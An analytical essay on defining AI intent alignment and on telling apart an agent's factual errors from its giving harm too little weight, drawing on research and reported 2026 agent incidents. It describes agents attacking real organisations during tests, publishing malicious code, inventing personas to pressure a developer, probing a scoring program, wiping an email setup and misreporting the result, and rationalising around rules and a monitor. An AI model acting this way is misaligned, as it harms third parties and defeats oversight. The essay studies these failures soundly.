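In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers now often call this *intent alignment*, to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment". It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. By this definition, an assistant who learns more about the world becomes more useful but no more aligned.

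Christiano expects an aligned assistant to make errors, such as misunderstanding an instruction or building a misaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Two other errors he lists lead directly to underestimates of harm. The assistant may not know enough about the world to foresee a side effect, or it may foresee the effect but not know that its operator would mind.

Suppose again that a company asks an AI agent to tidy up its cloud storage. One agent deletes a volume because it doesn't realise that customers' records are on it. Another deletes the volume knowing that the records will disappear, because it thinks the company would be glad to lose them now that the customers' accounts have been closed for years. The company actually wants to keep the records, so the second agent has made a factual error about the company's values, which it could have corrected by asking.

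Agent B, from the earlier example of the deleted volume, could have known what would happen and how much the company would mind, but still given the loss too little weight. Christiano's allowance for ignorance doesn't cover that error.

If an AI's only aim were to do what its operator wanted, each $w$ it used in the severity formula would be an estimate of the operator's weight, so all its errors about severity would be factual. Agent B is different because it has a weight of its own, which it doesn't change to match the company's. But it gives the customers' losses *some* weight, so it could be partly trying to do what the company wants. Christiano admits that his definition is very imprecise, and it doesn't settle how much concern an agent needs to count as aligned.

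"Trying to do what the operator wants" has two readings. Christiano imagines an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The *de re* reading requires trying to do the specific thing the person wants, and the assistant fails it because he isn't trying to buy oranges. He meets the *de dicto* reading because he is trying to buy whatever the person wants, though he is wrong about what that is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so he counts the assistant as aligned. He thinks the *de re* reading is defensible but would bring in problems that are less urgent and need different solutions.

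An aligned assistant should also try to find out what its operator wants. Christiano expects it to decide whether to ask by considering how important the decision is to the operator, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. Suppose the storage agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company wants the records, and deleting them wrongly would be 100 times as bad for the company as a needless question. Asking is worthwhile because the expected harm of deleting the records without asking is 0.1 × 100 = 10 times the harm of a needless question. An agent that doesn't ask may still be trying to help if it underestimated how much the company cares, but not if it knew and didn't care itself.

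### How wrong can a helper be?

The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned this definition in a public discussion with Christiano. He imagined an AI that uses a hand-written procedure to work out what its user wants. The procedure generally works well, but it fails to discover that the user objects to "mindcrime", which means mistreating conscious minds inside a computer simulation. This AI seems aligned by Christiano's definition. But Dai thought some errors about a user's values must be too grave for anyone to say that the AI was still trying to do what the user wanted, though he didn't know how grave an error had to be.

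Christiano replied that failing to notice the problem with mindcrime is a moral error, not a failure of alignment. He contrasted this with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone because it is too weak to do so openly. That AI is misaligned because it knows people don't want to die, which is why it keeps the plot secret. Christiano also accepted that an aligned AI could kill everyone by mistake. We therefore can't judge from the number of deaths whether an AI was aligned, but secrecy can be good evidence that it knew people would object.

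No AI will know every relevant fact about our preferences, so anyone trying to build an "aligned" AI has to allow for some mistakes. Christiano thought that nobody had yet found a convincing way to define how many to allow, and that there might be no sharp boundary between success and failure.

Dai suggested measuring alignment by how much of the possible good an AI would achieve with unlimited computing power. This would exclude mistakes that the AI makes only because it can't think long enough. Christiano objected that this measure would also exclude the mistakes they had been discussing, which come from an AI's imperfect understanding of people. Those mistakes matter a lot in practice, because real AIs have limited computing power.

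Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, gave an example that is harder to classify. A program infers a person's goals from her behaviour, but its assumptions about how people behave are wrong, so it pursues an entirely different goal. We could say that it is trying to help her but misunderstands what she wants, or that it is pursuing something unrelated to what she wants. Kosoy argued that whether a program is intent-aligned seems to depend on how we interpret it, not only on what it computes.

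Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who defends Christiano's approach, answered that Kosoy's program was probably not aligned. He agreed that the boundary was fuzzy but expected most cases to be fairly clear to someone with all the information. It would help to know how the program responds to correction. If it abandons its guess when the person objects, it makes sense to call the guess a mistake about her wishes. If it understands the objection and carries on, it is no longer plausible to say that it is "trying to help", however small the original error was.

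Shah likes to divide the problem into motivation and competence because he thinks a well-motivated AI is much less likely to cause human extinction, even if it makes mistakes. Dai worried that this division makes problems of "competence" sound less important, although they include helping people understand their own values. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted a stronger definition of alignment than Christiano's. He thought an AI should count as aligned only if a moral error by its developers wouldn't automatically lead to a catastrophe.

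Another participant, Alex Zhu, argued that an AI could try to do the right thing and still cause a catastrophe if it didn't recognise which decisions it should check with people first. Christiano thought these decisions were often easy to recognise. An AI doesn't need much wisdom to see that a binding agreement restricting all its future behaviour is a big decision, even if judging the agreement's merits would take great sophistication. It can usually identify a big decision by how irreversible the action is and how many resources it uses. On this view, an agent can predict that a harm may be severe without knowing exactly how bad it would be.

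Dai doubted that reversibility was so easy to separate from values. We call an action reversible if someone can restore the things we care about, even if other consequences remain. When a company recovers deleted records from a backup, the files may be on a different disk, but nobody minds. To judge that the deletion was reversible, an agent has to know that the records matter and their location doesn't.

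Alex Turner, who studies how to limit the side effects of AI, replied that an AI may not need to know the right values to avoid large impacts. It could avoid actions that greatly change its ability to achieve various goals. He reported experiments, unpublished at the time, in which this worked even with randomly chosen goals. This approach could help prevent an AI from deleting records, because losing data limits what it can do later. It seems less promising for preventing an AI from publishing a hospital's therapy notes, which could ruin a patient's life while leaving the AI's options almost unchanged.

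### Misreading the user

Researchers who test AI agents need a rule for deciding which failures to count. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, clicking and typing. They reworded ordinary tasks in ways that made unsafe behaviour more likely but kept the requests realistic and harmless. In one task, the user wanted to create a restricted account, and the agent allowed password logins across the whole system, which made the system easier to attack.

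Jones and colleagues classify this as a *goal alignment failure*. The agent misread an ambiguous request, concluded that the system-wide change was required, and made it deliberately. They use the term *general mistake* for cases where an agent understands what the user wants but reasons or acts badly in trying to achieve it. For example, it may know that the user wants to keep a file but click Delete instead of Save.

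Christiano would classify the login case differently, because he thinks an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction. Jones and colleagues draw the line elsewhere because they expect general mistakes to become rarer as agents become more capable, and they want to study safety problems that won't go away by themselves. But a more capable agent should also be better at interpreting ambiguous requests. They also attribute the failures partly to an "inability" to reason consistently about what users intend, which sounds like a problem of competence.

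Their results somewhat support their view that capability won't solve the problem. They took the tasks on which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had done the worst damage and tried them on the larger Claude Opus 4.5. In one group of these tasks, researchers confirmed harmful behaviour in up to 80 percent of cases. However, the tasks were selected for being especially dangerous, and the method included rewording them again if they didn't produce harm at first, so the figure doesn't measure how often Opus would misread an ordinary user.

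Jones and colleagues distinguish deliberate harm from a slip using the reasoning an agent writes as it works. They call this an imperfect proxy, because the written reasoning may not match what produced the action. OpenAI's agent Operator didn't provide this reasoning, so they had to judge whether any harm was deliberate from its actions and what appeared on the screen.

Three researchers checked the study's automatic evaluator by majority vote. They confirmed 79.5 percent of the harmful cases they examined and agreed with 98 percent of its verdicts on 50 supposedly harmless ones. To confirm a harmful case, they had to agree with the evaluator's description of the agent's actions, its judgment of the harm, its interpretation of the user's intention and its analysis of the agent's reasoning. The 79.5 percent therefore measures accuracy across all four parts together, not how reliably the evaluator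 distinguishes misalignment from a mistake.

### Good intentions and failed rescues

*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores what an AI achieves separately from what it seems to care about. It tests models in 150 simulated conflicts between human interests and an AI's own survival or goals. In one, rising pressure threatens to blow up a factory with workers still inside, and the AI in charge can save them only by diverting power in a way that permanently destroys its own system.

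The *task success rate* measures how often the situation ends well for people. The *alignment success rate* measures how often the AI's reasoning consistently prioritizes human interests, regardless of the result. The judge also considers the AI's actions but gives them less weight. An AI that tries to save the workers but chooses the wrong sequence of actions can therefore fail the task and still count as aligned.

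The gap between task success and alignment success was largest for weaker models. Without video, GPT-4o-mini had a task success rate of 35.1 percent and an alignment success rate of 47.3 percent, so in at least 12 percent of its runs, it failed despite reasoning that put people first. The two rates were closer in scenarios where an AI could protect its own future by deceiving people. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.6 percent on both in the text version of these scenarios. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models fail in these scenarios largely because of their values rather than poor planning.

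GPT-5 judged alignment, and its verdict matched a human's in 89 of 100 sampled runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 67.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. These figures imply about 66 percent agreement by chance, which is this high when one verdict is much more common than the other. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and had the highest overall alignment score, so a check by a different model would be useful.

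An AI can also put people first and still give them too little weight. Suppose the workers' lives should count for 1,000 points, but an AI gives them 100 and its own survival 50. It will sacrifice itself to save them, so its reasoning will look aligned. But it would let them die to avoid a loss of 200 points, which is a terrible choice by the correct weights. The alignment score measures which consideration the AI treats as more important in a particular conflict, not how much more important.

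An AI's stated reasoning can also make a problem with how it weighs its values look like a mistake about the stakes. Giving great weight to its own survival could make an AI too quick to believe that the workers have already left. It would then write that nobody was in danger, and a judge might attribute the workers' deaths to a factual mistake. People's moral views can similarly alter their estimates of harm, so a sincere explanation in factual terms doesn't prove that values played no part.

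### When the AI isn't working properly

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) use "misalignment" more narrowly. They call a harmful act *misuse* if it results from harmful input or from someone corrupting the model, and *malfunction* if the model's abilities or another part of the system fails. They reserve *misalignment* for a reliably working AI that does something harmful in a harmless situation because of its own reasoning and values. They tested 21 models and found that misalignment in this sense was common.

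Chen and colleagues include "capability-driven value misalignment" in their classification. It comes from limitations in a model's abilities, such as a tendency to make things up or to generalise badly from what it has learned. The AI may then misinterpret instructions, misuse tools or draw false conclusions. Despite the name, they class it as malfunction because they think other researchers have used "misalignment" for too many different problems.

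In the researchers' example of a mistake, a fire has trapped a man named Alex in a locked storage room. The AI controlling the building may use the emergency override only when this is necessary to protect human life. When Alex asks it to open the door, it answers that it isn't permitted to open emergency doors. In their example of actual misalignment, an AI summarises patient records at a hospital. When a rush of patients arrives, it proposes sending the records to an outside service so that it can work faster.

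Either error could be of the other kind. The AI in the burning building may have overlooked the exception to its rule, or it may have understood the exception and given too little weight to Alex's life. The hospital's AI may have valued speed above privacy, or it may not have realised that sending the records would disclose them. Chen and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by assuming that the hospital's AI is functionally reliable. This assumption is sensible when designing a test, but an AI that usually reasons well can still overlook something.

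### What Anthropic asks Claude to consider

Developers can also influence how a model judges harm before it makes any errors. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, not merely to carry out its operator's wishes. The weight Claude gives to a harm is therefore meant to be more than an estimate of how much somebody else cares about it.

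When Claude decides whether helping with a request would be too harmful, Anthropic asks it to consider factors that include these:

| Factor | What Claude has to predict | What Claude has to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | What people asking for this are likely to do | Nothing |
| Severity and reversibility | What people would lose and whether they could get it back | How bad the loss would be |
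| Number of people affected | How many would be harmed | Whether twice as many victims make a harm twice as bad |
| What Claude's help adds | What the user could do without it | How much it matters that the harm might happen anyway |
| Claude's responsibility | Whether it would cause the harm directly or distantly | How much less a distant contribution should count |
| Consent | Whether only people who accepted the risk would bear it | How far their consent makes the harm acceptable |
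| Signs of harmful intent | What the user plans to do | Nothing, if they serve only as evidence |

Most of the factors require both prediction and weighing. Consent, for example, depends partly on what the people affected have agreed to, but knowing that doesn't tell Claude how much to respect a person's decision to risk her own health. Responsibility has less to do with how bad the harm is for its victim. Someone who dies from a poison loses just as much whether Claude explained how to make it or only named a book that did. If Claude gives less weight to the death in the second case, it is judging its own conduct, not the severity of the death.

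Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use its help to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are high.

A simple calculation shows how such a threshold can contain a weight. Let $p$ be the share of users who will misuse an answer, $h$ the harm each of them will do, and $b$ the benefit to each of the others. Refusing is better if

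$$p \cdot h > (1-p) \cdot b$$

If Claude should refuse a request when the probability of misuse is one in a million, each misuse must be more than 999,999 times as bad as helping one honest user is good. Claude can answer a request it should have refused because it underestimates how likely misuse is, underestimates what a misuser could do, or gives the resulting deaths too little weight. The first two errors are wrong predictions, but only the first is about probability.

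### Three errors under five rules

In the storage examples, an agent could make three errors that a researcher might have to classify. It may not know that customers' records are on the volume, it may not know that the company wants to keep them, or it may know both and give the loss too little weight. Researchers disagree most about the second error. Jones and colleagues would call it an alignment failure if the agent deliberately deleted the records, while Christiano would say the agent was aligned but mistaken.

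The table applies each rule to the three errors. Its last column uses the division of Anthropic's factors into prediction and weighing. An asterisk marks a classification inferred from a rule because the source doesn't discuss that error directly.

| Error | Christiano | Jones and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Anthropic's factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen effect | Aligned but mistaken | General mistake, if the agent understood the user* | Aligned, even if the task fails | Malfunction | Wrong prediction* |
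| Unknown preference | Aligned but mistaken | Alignment failure, if the agent acts deliberately | Aligned, if its reasoning puts people first* | Malfunction, if limited ability is the cause* | Wrong prediction about the operator* |
| Known but underweighted harm | Misaligned* | Alignment failure* | Misaligned, if something else takes priority over people* | Misalignment, if the AI is working reliably* | Wrong weight* |

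## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about underestimated harm

To apply any of these rules, a researcher has to find out what an agent knew before it did damage. Anthropic faced this problem in July 2026, when it discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises it had intended as practice.

### An operational failure?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In the tests, models had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

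Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, it attacked the real company. It eventually wrote in its reasoning each time that the system was real, but continued anyway. In two of the runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public library that programmers install software from, and fifteen real systems ran it. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was a simulation, partly because the computers it reached showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year. When automated security scanners installed the program, the model took them for actors in the exercise.

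An unnamed research model lost contact with its target and broke into another company's system instead. It first treated what it found as part of the exercise, but stopped when it concluded the system was real.

Anthropic thought these incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) On this account, the models were like Anton, the cook who expected no harm because a waiter had misinformed him. Anthropic also pointed out that test designers often make simulations realistic, so a real-looking target isn't clear evidence that a test has gone wrong. But it conceded that, whatever the model believed, the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior", which is mild language for an attack on strangers.

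### Anthropic changes its mind

On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew much of its earlier account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they said they believed. It now classed their behaviour as misalignment and named two forms. *Biased reasoning* is interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and *recklessness* is continuing a task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

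| Model | What it said about its target | What it did | Anthropic's view in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Continued until its time ran out | The most worrying: it ignored strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Stopped attacking that company | It misread the evidence but showed some concern about real effects |
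| Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Continued until the company's system stopped responding | Reckless: it didn't check whether it had permission |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | Tried eight times to end the task, and kept going when it couldn't | Less worrying than the others, on a preliminary look |

### Would the truth have stopped them?

Anthropic tested this by replaying a run from shortly before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the program, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it kept acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent.

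This looks like Agent B, which knew how many customers would lose their records and deleted them anyway. But a model can say that a target might be real and still think it very unlikely. When the researchers added a line stating that the model had reached the public internet, it never published the program by the original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Anthropic calls the model's avoidance of real targets a positive sign. It seems a weak one to me, because even the security agent that gave real damage a fifth of its proper weight would have stopped once it was certain that the system was real.

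An exchange during one of these replays is more revealing. Asked how likely it was that the target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead in that case, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent. In the security agents' formula, with $g$ for the gain if the internet is simulated and $L$ for the loss if it is real, going ahead at 5 percent makes sense only if

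$$0.95 \cdot g > 0.05 \cdot L, \text{ or } L < 19 \cdot g$$

At 1 percent, the limit is 99 times $g$. The model had received no new evidence between its two answers, but the lower number made the same conduct easier to defend. Its next step was only to register an account, though, and it promised to stop if it met an identity check that looked real. In all the cases where it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 percent of the time.

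The research model is a less clear case of misjudged stakes than it first seems. It ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have a 43 percent chance of stopping within a hundred. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and a model that has explained away one company's name may explain away the next for the same reason.

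In another set of replays, the instructions let the research model stop without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. So it may have persisted in the original run because nothing in its instructions allowed it to stop, rather than because it cared more about the hidden information than about strangers' computers.

Opus 4.7 made a different error, which was largely about permission and which information corrected. In follow-up questions, it said in 89 percent of its answers that the company was real and in 75 percent that it had authorisation. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model acted against the company's site (69 percent of replays before, 67 percent after). A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23 percent, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.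 But in its reasoning, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of replays. In this it resembles Carlo, who could have read the allergy list. Permission also wouldn't have determined how severe the harm was. In one run, the model deleted a user's account. A deal between the company and the test's organisers might have made that allowable, but the user would have lost just as much.

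### A developer judging its own models

Anthropic has an interest in how people classify these incidents, because misalignment suggests that something is wrong with its product, while an operational failure suggests that it needs better network settings. Its move to the less flattering description and its decision to publish the Mythos 5 transcript both count in favour of its September assessment. But Anthropic also chose the experiments, relied heavily on AI models to grade the results, and calls its ratings of the incidents subjective.

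Some outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI tested Mythos 5 in July with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the case that drew most attention, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and, when he refused, invented people to pressure him.

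Anthropic replayed this run too. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, added to the model's notes before the attack, cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83 to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5 percent. If the model had merely lacked a fact, supplying the fact should have helped at either stage.

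Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found Mythos 5 often acknowledged that proceeding would cause harm and then proceeded. It is hard to explain this as underestimating the harm. AISI also found that the model frequently justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated in its reasoning, so the same model both denied the harm and continued after admitting it.

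In a simulated version of the earlier incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice that they are being tested. If they notice the test, their good behaviour is weaker evidence of how much weight they give to real harm.

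METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. By contrast, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but removed nothing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's November report as separate from its inquiry into the hacking incidents.

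### What an agent says afterwards

In April 2026, without any attack, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS after guessing the scope of a command. If the agent expected the command to delete less than it did, it misjudged the stakes. But as with Carlo, failing to check can also be a sign of caring too little about the loss.

An agent's later explanation can't settle this, since it may be a plausible story that had nothing to do with the deletion. The answers also change a lot with the wording of the question, so they can't all be reports of one settled belief. When Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to attack the real company, the researchers asked who exactly had authorised it, and every time it conceded that nobody had. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the question included an assurance that its operators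 wouldn't read the reply.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes an agent whose own account was plainly wrong. The agent, Ash, ran on a server and had its own email account. A researcher who was not its owner told it a secret, a made-up password, and later pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. It suggested wiping its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and went ahead when she did. Ash lost access to its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software. The next day, Ash posted online that "Nuclear options work", although the wipe had left the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

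Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations. Ash may not have realised that its owner would also lose the use of the email system, which would be a wrong prediction. Or it may have faced a conflict between obeying its owner and keeping someone else's secret, in which case its choice would depend on how it weighed the two. They don't claim to have established that this conflict existed.

The word "nuclear" and the request for confirmation suggest that Ash had some idea of how drastic the step was, though it asked the person who wanted the email gone rather than the person who would bear the loss. It also overestimated the benefit, because it thought that wiping its own setup would destroy the secret. An agent can therefore act disproportionately without underestimating the harm, if it overestimates the benefit.

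### Knowing and carrying on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR inferred that the agents were trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), citing METR, reports that OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Opus 4.7 failed differently, because it took its target to be part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents recognised the limit and crossed it, so they didn't need to underestimate anything to attack. They may also have had a poor idea of how much damage they would do, since "out of scope" describes what an agent is allowed to do, not how much harm will result. But with a correct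 estimate of the damage, they would have learned nothing new about whether they were allowed to cause it.

Sorting all such incidents by whether the written reasoning contains an admission would be a mistake, because an agent that writes "this is out of scope" and one that writes "this is only a simulation" may both be determined to finish the task. The second has merely found a description of the situation that makes finishing it look harmless.

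### "Just a small weapon"

Khursheed and colleagues studied how a model comes to produce such descriptions. They taught versions of a small open model to follow a written set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then gave those versions and the original model further training that rewarded answers that broke that rule. By the end, the versions taught the rules gave harmful answers about as often as the original.

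Their reasoning was very different, though. The models that had learned the rules preceded 92 percent of their harmful answers with an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model, which often gave no justification at all. The gap is wide, but an AI judge classified the reasoning and the experiment used one small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

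In one example, a model's reasoning described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". A shiv is a small weapon, so no fact about shivs would correct the description. The underestimate is in the word "just", which dismisses what a small weapon can do to a person. Other excuses of this type make claims that could be false, such as that nobody will use the answer. Training had rewarded a result, and the models produced whichever kind of reason would permit it.

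The reasons might still matter if a model that has learned to avoid harm can answer a harmful request only after concluding that the rule doesn't apply, a step that a model without the rule wouldn't need. In that case, removing the excuse should restore the refusal. Khursheed and colleagues tried something close to this by reminding the models of their rules, both in the instructions and at the start of their reasoning. Neither reminder brought the rate of harmful answers close to its level before the harmful training. The excuses may still have had an effect, because reminding a model of a rule doesn't rebut an argument that the rule doesn't apply. But the result suggests that forgetting the rule wasn't why the models broke it.

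### Is a convenient false belief an error of fact?

Mythos 5's statement that it was in a simulation was false, and anyone with access to the network settings could have checked it. The motive for a claim doesn't change what the claim is about. A man who dismisses a serious cough because he is afraid of doctors is still wrong about his lungs.

The model's belief that it was in a simulation may have been convenient, but it also had some reasonable basis. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1 percent of the original's actions were followed by a clear statement that the system was real. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the original had good reasons to expect a simulation.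 Its instructions said it had no internet access, and it had spent much of its training in simulations.

Suppose a model is 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real rise from 1 to 99 to 1,024 to 99, so the model should now be about 91 percent sure that it is real. In practice, the signs may not be independent, because a designer who copied the internet well would reproduce many of them together. A model could therefore look for something a copy would get wrong. The research model tried to do that, but Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test.

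The timing is also suspicious. When researchers paused the run and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems, it answered yes most often, up to 88 percent of the time, shortly after it decided to publish the program. By the time it published, it almost never answered yes, although it had been dealing with real websites in between. A model that was simply following the evidence would probably have answered yes more often as the run went on.

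So the false belief seems to have depended partly on how strongly the model was driven to finish. I think it is still an error of fact, but it differs from Agent A's, which an accurate list would have corrected. When Anthropic gave the research model unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, the model attacked none of them but always looked for others that might be simulated, so it was still just as likely to form another false belief after the first was corrected.

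Anyone who accepts such beliefs at face value will also misclassify the harm. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which uses another AI model to look for dangerous behaviour, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions when it could not read Mythos 5's reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could, because the talk of a simulation misled the monitor too.

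If a model's motivation to finish a task distorts how it reads evidence, then changing how it responds to failure should improve its factual judgment. Anthropic found some evidence of this when it compared Mythos 5 with a version that had received more training in respecting limits, including on impossible tasks where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Biased reasoning averaged about 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the other version, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). An AI model did the scoring, the test used only twelve invented scenarios, and the extra training may have taught several things at once. But training a model to give up on impossible tasks doesn't teach it whether a particular website is real, and the version with more of this training was still less inclined to explain the evidence away.
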